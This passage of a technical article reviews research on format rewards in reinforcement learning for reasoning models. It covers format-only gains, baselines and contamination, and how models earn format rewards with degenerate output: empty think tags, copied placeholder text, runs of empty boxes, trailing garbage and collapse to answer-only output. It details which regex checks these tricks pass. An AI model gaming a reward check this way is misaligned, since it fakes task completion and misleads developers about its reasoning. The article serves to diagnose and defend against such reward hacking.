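| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B, built on Llama 3.1 | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

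DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH500 when rewarded only for putting its answer in a valid box. It could probably already solve many of those problems but did not present the answers in a readable way. Mathstral-7B barely improved under the format reward, from 51.4% to 52.0%, but reached 61.8% when rewarded for correct answers instead.

Small differences in the table mean little. A single AIME problem changes the three-test average by 1.1 points, and the gap between the two rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is only slightly larger.

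To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a length reward, which peaks when a response uses half of the maximum length. A badly formatted response can't get a positive total reward, whatever its length. With both rewards, the 7B model averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when the reward was based on true answers, although two AIME problems account for more than half of that difference.

They also report that the combined reward achieves over 90% of the performance of true-answer training on all six models. That percentage compares final scores, which include what each model could do before training. By the same measure, the untrained 72B model already achieves 87%. The combined reward produces 78% of the gain from true-answer training for the 72B model and 85% for OctoThinker. Because the reward combines format and length, these results don't show that format alone can replace reference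 answers.

### The format reward in *Spurious Rewards*

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an even weaker check, which gave a reward of 1 to any response with at least one non-empty box. After 300 steps on DeepScaleR problems, this format reward had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.4% to 63.2%, a gain of 13.8 points. Training with true answers instead added 29.1 points, training with deliberately incorrect answers added 24.1, and assigning rewards at random added 21.4.

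Random rewards did better than the format reward, so learning to write a box can't be the main reason for all these gains. Shao and colleagues found another change that accompanied the gains. Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without.

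The format reward made the model write code more often. By step 150, 93% of responses contained code and accuracy had reached 71.4%. About three quarters of the net improvement came from 152 problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. Shao and colleagues then tested whether the improvement depended on code by rewarding a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python. Under that rule, the format reward no longer improved the model.

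Between steps 150 and 300, accuracy fell by about 8 points. The format reward can therefore lower accuracy after its early benefits, even in a strong mathematics model. Xin and colleagues describe a plateau instead, but they discuss only about 100 steps of training.

The gains also depended on the model family. The table shows how often the untrained models wrote code, how accurate they were with and without it, and how they responded to the format reward.

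| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | Large gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Clear gain |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | None written | Not listed | Roughly flat |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Loss |

The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lost accuracy under the plain format reward but gained 8.9 points when the reward also required answers to contain no Python. Writing code hurt this model's accuracy, so discouraging it helped. Llama models generally didn't benefit from the format reward either. OctoThinker, a Llama model with further training, did benefit in the other study, so a model's family is a poor guide to what the reward will bring out.

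Changes in code use cannot explain every gain from the format reward. Qwen2.5-7B did worse when it used code, and it improved with the format reward, but Shao and colleagues do not list format among the rewards that reduced its code use. One possible explanation is that its answers became more readable, though Shao and colleagues did not isolate that effect for this model.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Clipping can favor behavior that is already likely, even when the rewards carry no information. A format reward does carry information, so clipping is less needed to explain its gains. Xin and colleagues disabled clipping completely and still obtained a large gain from rewarding format and length together.

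### Prompts, baselines and leaked test problems

A gain depends on the starting score, which is unusually unstable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model on MATH500 with five prompts and also measured how many responses had an answer that the scoring program could read.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, asking for a box | 49.4% | 78.9% |
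| Only the label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, asking for a box | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A longer prompt with detailed answer instructions | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, the untrained model scored 63.2%, the same as with the default prompt after 300 steps of format training. It scored even higher with irrelevant Latin text. Readability doesn't fully explain these differences, since the "Math Problem" label produced fewer readable responses than the default prompt but more correct ones. Like training, a prompt can apparently switch the model to a different way of writing solutions.

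Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported scores for untrained models that were well below Qwen's official results or those from a standardised evaluation. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce the same gains without training. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair where the official scores used few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, and the papers' scores came from the question alone.

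The measured gain from the format reward also changed as the *Spurious Rewards* project developed. An early account, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives 19.8 points. Chandak and colleagues quote 16.4, and the June 2025 paper gives 13.8. Over the same period, the gain from true answers rose from 24.6 to 29.1 points. All three sources report a gain from the format reward, but its size is uncertain.

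Another criticism is that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to such contamination. It tests random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and rewards for the model's most common wrong answer, but not a format reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that misleading rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, although this could also happen because the model's output became readable or its method improved.

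Newer problems give mixed evidence about the format reward. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' release, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on true answers changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Xin and colleagues found that format training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 3.3% to 16.7%, the same score as training with true answers, but this means the model went from solving one problem to solving five.

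Average accuracy on AIME 2025 and two other test sets rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with true answers. Xin and colleagues consider all three sets uncontaminated, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. A misleadingly low baseline could still explain some or all of it, because an untrained model that presents its answers badly will score too low on new problems too.

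### A small model that lost its accuracy

A small experiment in 2026 had the opposite result. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside answer tags. During training, the experimenter measured how many responses had the tags and how often the last number in a response was correct.

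Three runs used different rewards. The first rewarded only the tags. The second used a lenient extractor that accepted the correct number anywhere in the response, including the working. The third combined these, weighting lenient accuracy at 0.7 and the tags at 0.3. The table shows each measure at the start and after 100 steps.

| Reward | Responses with tags | Last-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
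| Tags only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Lenient accuracy only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With the tags-only reward, compliance reached 96.8% by step 20, and accuracy had already dropped to 6.0%. Most of the drop happened before the reward saturated, while the responses still differed in format and the reward was still changing the model. This timing counts against the experimenter's suggestion that saturation helped cause the collapse by removing a signal that could protect accuracy.

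The lenient accuracy reward had the reverse effect on the tags, with compliance falling to 6.2%. It gave the model no incentive to keep them, but that alone doesn't explain the fall. Responses with more working contain more numbers that might match the answer, so the reward may have favoured a style that omitted the tags. The lenient reward doesn't always reduce compliance, since it raised it from 23.0% to 39.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

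In the combined run, accuracy rose almost as much as it did with the lenient accuracy reward alone. Tag use also increased, and most responses had the tags. At least in this setting, adding a format reward to an accuracy reward did not prevent the model from learning to solve problems.

The experiment is too small to establish how often any of this happens. Each reward had only one run, evaluated on 50 problems, and the tags-only run used different hardware from the others. The fall to 2.5% persisted over five evaluations, so it is probably not measurement noise, but a run with another random seed might not reproduce it. The differences of about 7 points in the other runs are less certain.

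### Why the results differ

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of responses has the right format. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy of those responses and $a_0$ the accuracy of the rest, as measured by whatever extractor is in use. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = f a_1 + (1-f)a_0$$

If training makes the format more common without changing either group's accuracy, $A$ changes by $(a_1-a_0)\Delta f$, where $\Delta f$ is the increase in the fraction of well-formatted responses. A strict extractor sets $a_0$ close to zero, so $A$ can rise a lot even if the model solves no additional problems. A tolerant extractor shrinks this part of the gain. Training can also raise or lower $a_1$, because it changes what the model writes inside and around the required layout.

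A rough calculation from Xin and colleagues' data attributes about three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH500 from format training to a larger number of well-formatted responses. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, format training raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1% and the share of well-formatted responses from 87.3% to 96.3%. The untrained model scored 50.8% under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The calculation assumes that only well-formatted responses could count as correct, in which case accuracy among them rose from 70.7% to 72.8%. Training with true answers raised it to 77.9%.

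With greedy decoding, the format gain was much larger, at about 22 points. Repetition may explain some of the difference. Xin and colleagues found that the model often repeated itself at the start of training, for example by writing one box after another, and that this disappeared within 15 steps. Removing the repetition makes answers easier to read, but it also changes how the model writes.

Xin and colleagues got a similar gain by fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted outputs, which brought accuracy to 71.3%. Fine-tuning on reference solutions instead brought it to 51.3%, below the untrained model's accuracy. Selecting outputs for their format was enough to improve this model, perhaps because boxed answers in its pretraining data usually came at the end of complete solutions.

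The same method gives a very different result for the 0.5B model. In another run from the same starting model, 41.7% of the first responses had tags, and 10.0% of all the first responses had the correct answer inside them. So about 24% of tagged responses were right before training. After training on tags alone, every response had tags but only 2.5% were right. Training therefore made tagged responses much less accurate as well as more common, perhaps because the model learned to produce degenerate output.

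The models that gained accuracy may still have learned to reason better. Xin and colleagues looked for new abilities in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by allowing 64 attempts at each problem. The untrained model and the format-trained model each solved 94.0% of MATH500 at least once, and the model trained with true answers solved 94.4%. Format training made correct answers more likely on a single attempt but did not noticeably increase the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. This test doesn't show whether the model reasoned better on a typical attempt, since a model can become more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally.

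### The baseline control

A developer can begin to separate these explanations by applying the same double scoring that would improve the ablations to the outputs of the untrained and trained models. If the two models score the same with a tolerant extractor, training only made the answers easier to extract.

The next step is to give the untrained model a suitable prompt, with the same sampling settings and token limit as the trained model. This can elicit a solution style that the original prompt didn't, and can reduce repetition and unfinished responses, which no extractor can repair. If the trained model's gain then disappears, it may still have reflected more correct solutions, but the developer could have obtained them without training. Any remaining gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, especially if it also appears on new problems and in other model families.

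The extractor needs checking too. On 500 responses from the untrained 0.5B model, the lenient extractor found nearly all the correct answers, but 30% of the responses it accepted did not give the correct number as their final answer. Taking the last number instead cut that error rate to about 4%. Developers should also choose the prompt using problems outside the test set, because picking the best of many prompts on the test set would inflate the baseline.

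The prompt results in *Spurious Rewards* come close to the second half of this control. With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, the untrained model matches the final score from format training, so format training has no final advantage. The untrained model scored highest with the Latin text. Training with true answers reached 78.5%, about 10 points above that score. The format-trained model also exceeded it briefly, by 2.6 points at step 150, but Shao and colleagues did not rescore both models' outputs with a more tolerant extractor, so this small lead could come from answers that were easier to extract.

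## How do models earn the format reward with empty or degenerate output?

A format check tests a response's layout, so a model can pass it with degenerate output, which lacks the content the developer wanted. An example is a pair of think tags with no reasoning between them. The 0.5B model trained on tags alone may have learned to write degenerate output.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Pattern matching doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so fluent text can't inflate the format reward, but filler in the required format still earns it.

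### The workarounds in Logic-RL

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, list seven workarounds that they saw during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The prompt asked for reasoning in think tags and a conclusion in answer tags. Under their early rules for checking this format, they repeatedly saw the model:

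- skip the thinking and answer directly
- put its reasoning inside the answer tags
- guess repeatedly without proper reasoning
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- give a correct answer in a form that the extractor couldn't read
- go back to thinking after it had already given an answer
- repeat the question, or write a phrase such as "thinking process here", instead of reasoning

The outputs Xie and colleagues list occurred in real training, but they don't say how often each one occurred or how the early rules worked. We therefore can't tell which outputs a developer should expect most or what reward each one earned. Skipping the think tags earns reward only if the check doesn't require them. A correct answer that the extractor can't read normally loses reward, so it looks more like a mistake than a workaround.

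They then tightened the rules and described the result as "nearly unhackable". The final scores still encourage guessing. A correct format earns 1 and a broken one −1. A correct answer adds 2, a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracts 2. A wrong guess in the right format therefore totals −0.5, while the right format with no readable answer totals −1. A puzzle with three characters has eight possible solutions, so blind guessing in the right format would average about −0.06. Reliable reasoning earns 3, but a model that can't yet solve the puzzle by reasoning does best by guessing.

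### Examples of degenerate output

For the equation 2x + 3 = 7, empty reasoning would be an opening and a closing think tag with nothing between them, followed by "2" in answer tags. The closest case in Logic-RL is the skipped thinking, though the paper doesn't mention tags that were literally empty. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training recipe for models that handle images as well as text, guards against empty reasoning by multiplying scores for the quality of the thinking, the answer, and the decision whether to think. Empty or irrelevant reasoning brings the product to zero. This safeguard is a precaution and isn't evidence that a model behaved this way. The format score is not part of the product, so an empty think block that passes the format check would still earn the format reward.

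A model could also earn the format reward by copying placeholder text from its prompt. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reprints the prompts from Logic-RL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and both illustrate the layout with the words "reasoning process here" and "answer here". A model that copies this example from Logic-RL's prompt produces all four tags in the right order without attempting the problem. The copy would earn nothing under Open-Reasoner-Zero's reward, which has no format term, because "answer here" never matches a reference answer. It would earn a separate format reward in full unless the check rejected these phrases.

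A model can also move its reasoning into the answer tags, for example by writing "Subtracting 3 gives 2x = 4, so x = 2" there and omitting the think tags. This hurts accuracy least, because the model still writes out its working, but software can no longer separate the reasoning from the answer. A bare guess, such as "5" in the answer tags and nothing else, contains no reasoning at all.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of repeated boxes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and then wrote one box after another, none containing a number. A rule-based checker rejected the response, but a language model acting as a judge accepted it. Across 500 problems from MATH500, the judge accepted 168 incorrect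 responses, while the rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 52 correct ones. This supports DeepSeek-AI's preference for rules, at least when the rules compare answers.

The base model produced the run of boxes, so a format reward didn't cause it. In Xin and colleagues' format-only runs, such repetition soon disappeared. But a weak format check could reinforce this kind of output if a base model already produces it. The recorded prediction was a pair of braces, so each box held two characters and no mathematics, which would satisfy a rule that the box must contain at least one character.

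Even empty boxes can pass such a rule if there are several of them. *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a pattern that looks for a box's opening brace, at least one character, and a later closing brace. A single empty box fails, but two in a row on the same line pass because the match can begin in one box and end in the other.

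### How two format checks score these outputs

*SATQuest* (2025), a project on logical reasoning, prints code for two format rewards adapted from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project. One gives 0.25 for each of four tags that appears exactly once. The other finds the first passage with think tags followed by answer tags and returns the share of the response that this passage covers. The table shows the scores this code gives to several degenerate responses.

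| Response | Tag count | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Empty think tags, then empty answer tags | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Placeholder text copied from the prompt with its tags | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All the reasoning in answer tags, no think tags | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty think tags, then all the reasoning in answer tags | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer tags first, think tags afterwards | 1.0 | 0 |
| The complete structure written twice | 0 | About 0.5 |
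| The complete structure, then an equal length of garbled text | 1.0 | About 0.5 |

Both checks give full marks to a response with four tags and no content. They differ in how they score tag order, repeated tags, and text after the answer. The tag count ignores that text, while the coverage score falls as the text gets longer. *SATQuest* doesn't report that its models wrote any of these responses during training, so the table shows only what the code would allow.

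### Text that runs on after the answer

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, compared a loose format with a strict one in zero RL. They ran this comparison on a base model with 104 billion parameters rather than on their main model, which has a trillion. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they added the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight.

The loose format required only a pair of think tags, followed by anything. With this format, responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stagnated. Tang and colleagues read the raw text and found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer instead of stopping properly. The strict format required think tags, then a closed pair of answer tags, then the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response. This stopped the rapid growth in length, and they used the strict format in all later training.

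They say that the model "exploits the loose format", but the stagnant reward suggests the behavior was less deliberate. The garbled text neither raised nor lowered the reward, since a response that answered and stopped earned the same as one that answered and continued for thousands of tokens. Whenever a response with trailing garbage scored above its group's average, the update made the garbage more likely too. A response that ran to the token limit also contained no stop token for the update to reinforce.

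The loss function, rather than the loose format, probably drove the length up. In the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues sum the update over all of a response's tokens without dividing by its length. In a separate test on the same model, summing this way made responses longer, while dividing by length kept their length steady. The format comparison likely used the same sum. If so, the loose format failed to stop growth that the loss function was already encouraging. Training that divides by length might produce much less trailing text under the same loose check.

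The strict format also added answer tags, required them to be closed and required the response to stop. The stop token is the most plausible fix for text that never stops, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from the other changes.

Tang and colleagues are also unclear about how much reward a response lost by failing to stop. By their formula, a correct response that never stopped would still earn the accuracy point, but they write that under the strict format only properly terminated responses "receive any credit". If that is literally true, a response that failed to stop also lost the accuracy reward, which would be a much stronger deterrent than losing only the format point.

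A stop token doesn't prevent padding before the answer. Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. When they raised the length limit from about 16,000 tokens to 32,000, responses nearly doubled in length with little gain in reward. They used the strict format throughout, so it presumably didn't prevent this growth.

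### When the check accepts an answer alone

Sanyal and colleagues tested what models do when the format check lets them choose between output formats. They trained six models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and logic. Their strict check required think tags followed by answer tags containing a boxed answer. Their composite check accepted any number of think-and-answer pairs and also accepted answer tags with no thinking before them. Correct answers earned a separate reward.

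Sanyal and colleagues report that every run with the composite check converged on output with only answer tags. They had expected the models to write longer reasoning for hard problems and none for easy ones. The table gives accuracy under the strict check and then under the composite check, first on GSM8K and then averaged over four test sets.

| Model | GSM8K | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
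| Gemma-3 4B | 72.4% → 73.1% | 64.9% → 63.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92.4% → 85.5% | 80.8% → 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86.2% → 82.9% | 75.9% → 71.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.5% → 84.8% | 80.3% → 77.8% |
| Yi 6B | 85.1% → 83.8% | 73.3% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% → 86.4% | 84.4% → 79.1% |

The strict check gave higher accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, and the average gain across all 24 was 3.6 points. The caption to the original results describes them as "notably mixed", which understates how consistently the strict check gave higher accuracy.

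The composite check expressly allowed an answer alone, so the models converged on one of the formats it was written to reward and did not exploit a loophole. Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless call the collapse a form of reward hacking, and they conclude that reinforcement learning inherently favors the simplest available format.

The prompts also differed. The strict prompt included the instruction that the model "first needs to think", while the composite prompt allowed it to choose to think if it wasn't comfortable answering. A model that followed the composite prompt literally would answer directly whenever it was confident, although Sanyal and colleagues regard the wording as neutral. Because the prompt and the check changed together, the accuracy gap can't be attributed to the check alone.

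The printed examples also show that a model can still reason after it stops using the think tags. All three come from a Qwen 7B model trained on mathematics. In two of them, the model trained with the composite check puts its working inside the answer tags. One of these responses begins "First, we need to find the area of the unit circle" and continues to a numerical answer. The third is just a guess, "10", to a problem whose answer is 13. The model gets all three problems wrong. We can't tell from three chosen examples how often it still reasoned.

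The strict check's pattern accepts empty think tags, but the printed examples from the strict runs contain real working, and the strict models were usually more accurate. This suggests that training does not always lead to the least effort that passes the check. A likely reason is that reasoning earned more correctness reward, and that models rarely write empty think tags unprompted.

The sizes of the rewards may help explain the collapse. In the composite runs, a correct answer scored 8 points more than a wrong one, and a valid format 7 more than an invalid one. If thinking raised Qwen's accuracy on its training problems by 6.9 percentage points, the gap on GSM8K, it would add about 0.55 to the average reward. That gain would disappear if longer responses with more tags also broke the format 8 percentage points more often. Sanyal and colleagues don't report format failures for the two styles,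 but a difference of that size is quite possible early in training.

### The nested formats and the fourfold reward

Sanyal and colleagues measured the preference for simple formats by rewarding three formats at once. The easy format required a box anywhere in the response, the medium format required answer tags around the box, and the hard format also required think tags before the answer tags. The three rewards were equal, and a response in the hard format collected all of them because it also met the easy and medium requirements.

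The models did learn the hard format, according to the section that reports the experiment, although the paper's introduction says the format "was never learned". In the experiment section, the reward for the box levels off within the first 200 to 300 steps, the reward for the answer tags rises next, and the reward for the full structure rises last. The caption describes the same sequence. This detailed account is more credible than the claim in the introduction.

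The order of the three curves is also weak evidence about the training algorithm. Any response in the hard format satisfies the medium one, and any response in the medium format satisfies the easy one. So at every step, at least as many responses must pass the easy check as the medium check, and at least as many must pass the medium check as the hard check, whatever method trained the model. The delay between the curves is a real result but unsurprising, since a model needs to produce a format before training can reinforce it.

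In another version, responses earned 1 point for passing the easy format check, 2 for the medium one and 4 for the hard one, and lost 4 points for failing any of them. The gap between passing and failing was therefore 5, 6 and 8 points, respectively. Training responds to differences in reward between responses, so the incentive to learn the hard format was only 1.6 times the incentive to learn the easy one, not four times as Sanyal and colleagues present it.

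With this modest change, the models still learned the box first, but after about 150 to 200 steps the medium and hard formats improved almost together. According to the paper's abstract, the collapse persists when the full format earns up to four times as much, but in this experiment the models made progress on the full format after a delay.

The strongest evidence that models prefer the easy format comes from a test in which a response could match only one of the three formats, all with equal rewards. Every run settled on the easy format, and the other two never improved, even though the prompt asked for the full think-and-answer structure. The reward therefore overrode the prompt. But the models gave up no reward by choosing the easy format, and they could still reason at length because it allowed any amount of text before the final box.

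Sanyal and colleagues also varied the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the model shifted to short responses and earned a higher reward. With 0.3, it stayed closer to the reference and earned less. The model therefore learned the shortcut during training, and a strong enough penalty can limit it. Both coefficients are large compared with the 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used, so a typical RLVR run may restrain the model far less.

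### Why degenerate output survives

Models are often more likely to produce degenerate output than the full structure. Sanyal and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt with GRPO. If 40% of a model's responses contained only an answer and 2% contained the full structure, about 92% of groups of five would include at least one answer-only response, but fewer than 10% would include the full structure. If the check gives both the same reward, the answer-only format has far more chances to be reinforced.

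Whether it keeps growing depends on what the reasoning is worth. Let $a_g$ and $a_d$ be the accuracy of genuine and degenerate responses, $f_g$ and $f_d$ the rates at which they pass the format check, and $w$ the size of the format reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, degenerate output earns more on average when

$$w(f_d - f_g) > a_g - a_d$$

The right-hand side is close to zero for problems that the model can't solve either way, and for problems so easy that it doesn't need to write anything down. In both cases, a small advantage in passing the check determines which output earns more reward.

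Suppose a response earns 1 for passing the format check and 1 for a correct answer. On a hard problem, genuine reasoning is correct 2% of the time and passes the format check 90% of the time, because some responses hit the token limit before closing their tags. Its average reward is therefore 0.92, while filler that always passes the check and never solves the problem earns 1. On a problem where filler is correct 20% of the time and reasoning 60%, the same format rates give an average of 1.5 for reasoning and 1.2 for filler. The mix of problems can therefore determine whether a model learns to reason or to put filler between the tags.

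Once degenerate output has taken over, GRPO may not correct it. If only one response in 1,000 still contains real reasoning, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including at least one. In the other groups, some responses may be more accurate by luck, but rewarding them doesn't favour reasoning because no response in the group contains any.

### Exploiting the check or skipping useless reasoning

A short or missing think block is sometimes appropriate. A model that can answer 2 + 2 directly gains nothing from writing out its working, and omitting it saves users time and money. *SAIL-RL* accounts for this in its reward by scoring the decision whether to think and the quality of the thinking separately. A model that skips the reasoning on a complex problem loses the main reward even when its answer is right.

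A model exploits the format check when it writes something only because the check rewards it. Copied placeholder text is a clear case, since it helps neither the model nor the reader. Empty think tags are more ambiguous. They may be the most honest way to satisfy a check that requires the tags when the problem needs no reasoning, but when the problem does need reasoning, the model is rewarded for thinking it didn't do.

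A developer can help separate these cases by having one checkpoint answer the same problems twice, once normally and once with a prompt that asks for working and a response that already begins with some. If accuracy doesn't change, the model was probably skipping reasoning it didn't need. If accuracy rises, training has suppressed useful reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues compared separately trained models, which shows what each training run produced but not whether the answer-only models could still have reached better answers by reasoning.

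Whether a direct answer is the better choice can differ between models and tasks. On GSM8K, Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy under the composite check, so a direct answer may have been better there. Gemma-3 12B lost 8.2 points on the same test.

### What to log

The total reward can rise while a model gets worse, so the format and accuracy rewards should be plotted separately. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' runs, at around step 600, the reward jumped and the responses became much shorter. They attribute the jump to the format reward and not to better answers, but they plot only the total reward. They support this explanation with the lower accuracy of the finished models, whereas separate curves would have shown directly which reward rose.

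A few simple measurements on each batch can reveal the degenerate forms:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Length of the text between the think tags, and the share of responses with almost none | Empty or skipped reasoning |
| Overlap between that text and the prompt | Copied placeholders and repeated questions |
| Share of the response inside the answer tags | Reasoning moved into the answer |
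| Number of times each tag and box appears | Repeated guesses and runs of empty boxes |
| Length of the text after the last closing tag | Trailing garbage |
| Share of responses that stop before the token limit | Responses that never finish |
| Length on problems that the model already solves | Padding that adds no accuracy |

The mean length of a model's think blocks can hide a problem that affects only some responses. If half the blocks are empty and the rest have doubled in length, the mean is unchanged. The share of very short blocks is a more useful measure, and developers should track it separately for easy and hard problems. A rise on easy problems alone may mean the model is efficiently skipping reasoning it doesn't need, while a rise on hard problems suggests that it has stopped trying to solve them and is still receiving the format reward.

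These measurements detect only the forms that someone has thought of, so developers also need to read samples. Tang and colleagues discovered the garbled endings that way, and Xie and colleagues revised their rules by continuously monitoring the model's outputs. Responses that earned the format reward but not the accuracy reward are the most useful to read, because filler appears there first. Developers should also read a few correct responses, since a lucky guess or a right answer followed by a page of garbage can earn the full reward.

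## How should the format check be written?

Most of the degenerate outputs described above earn reward because the format check has no rule against them. A developer can add such rules one at a time. The table shows the results of applying six versions of a check to six answers to 2x + 3 = 7, whose solution is 2. Each column includes all the rules from the columns to its left. The required layout is a pair of think tags followed by a pair of answer tags.

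| Response | All four tags present | Each exactly once | In order | Both blocks non-empty | Nothing outside them | Response stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Subtracting 3 gives 2x = 4, so x = 2" in think tags, then 2 in answer tags | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with a second pair of answer tags holding 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Answer block first, think block afterwards | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
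| Empty think block, then 2 in answer tags | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Complete structure, then unrelated text up to the token limit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "reasoning process here" and "answer here", copied from the prompt with their tags | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Requiring each tag to appear exactly once rules out the response with two answers. Without that rule, which answer counts depends on the extractor. The demonstration script *Granular Format Rewards for Eliciting Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Small Language Models* (Brown, 2025) takes whatever follows the last opening answer tag, so it would extract 5 from this response.

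The rule is easier to enforce correctly by counting the tags and then comparing their positions than by writing one long pattern. Brown's stricter pattern lists the tags in order with a wildcard inside each pair, but the wildcard can also match further tags. The pattern accepts the response with two answers if that response follows the line breaks in Brown's prompt, because the match runs from the first opening answer tag to the last closing one. A separate function in the script counts each tag and catches the repetition. An exact count does reject some good responses, such as one that mentions an answer tag in its reasoning.

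Hugging Face's ready-made check covers only the think block. Its unit tests show that it rejects a missing tag, text before the opening tag, a nested tag and a second think block. In the tests, an empty think block followed by an answer is expected to earn the full reward of 1.0, so accepting it is intentional. Of the six responses in the table, this check would reject only the one that puts the answer first.

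A rule that rejects empty tags should remove spaces and line breaks, then require at least one letter or digit. Some prompts, including Brown's, illustrate the layout with an ellipsis between the tags, and a model that copied those three dots would satisfy a rule that required only one character.

A format check meant to reject text outside the tags can easily miss some of it. The pattern in *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic*, from a small training library, has a wildcard between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag, so it accepts any amount of text there.

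The last rule in the table is needed when a model finishes the structure and then writes blank lines until it runs out of tokens. Without this rule, a check that ignores blank space would pass that response. The table's example doesn't show this, because the response that ran to the token limit had already failed. Termination is hard to test from the text, since software often deletes the end-of-sequence token when it converts tokens to characters. The developer can instead check the token list or the sampling program's record of why it stopped. Tang and colleagues made the stop token part of their strict format in *Ring-Zero*.

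A response that copies the placeholder text from the prompt passes every version of the check. A rule against the exact phrase would catch that response but not a variant such as "my reasoning process here". Describing the layout in the prompt without sample text is safer, because the model then has no placeholder to copy.

### All-or-nothing scoring and credit per tag

A check with several rules can give one score for passing all of them or add up points for each part. *One RL to See Them All* (2025), which trains models on text and images, uses the tag count described earlier, which gives 0.25 for each tag that appears exactly once. It applies this check only to detection and grounding, where the model has to locate objects in an image. Mathematics, counting and other tasks with answers that a rule can check get only an accuracy reward.

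Credit per tag helps most when complete responses are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses have the complete layout, 20% have a closed think block but no answer tags, and the rest have no tags. If eight responses are sampled for each prompt, as *One RL to See Them All* does, the format rewards differ within only about 8% of the groups under all-or-nothing scoring. With credit per tag, they differ within about 85%, and in nearly all of those groups the model learns to write the think block.

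Giving credit per tag can't help if the model writes no tags at all. Brown's script gives credit this way, and one user reports in the comments that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model struggled with the layout at first but later followed it almost perfectly. Another user trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for about 30 steps and got a reward of zero throughout.

The price is that incomplete outputs earn something:

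| Output | 0.25 per tag | All rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Opening think tag, then reasoning up to the token limit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Closed think block, then an answer in plain text | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complete except that the answer block never closes | 0.75 | 0 |
| The four tags in reverse order with nothing between them | 1.0 | 0 |

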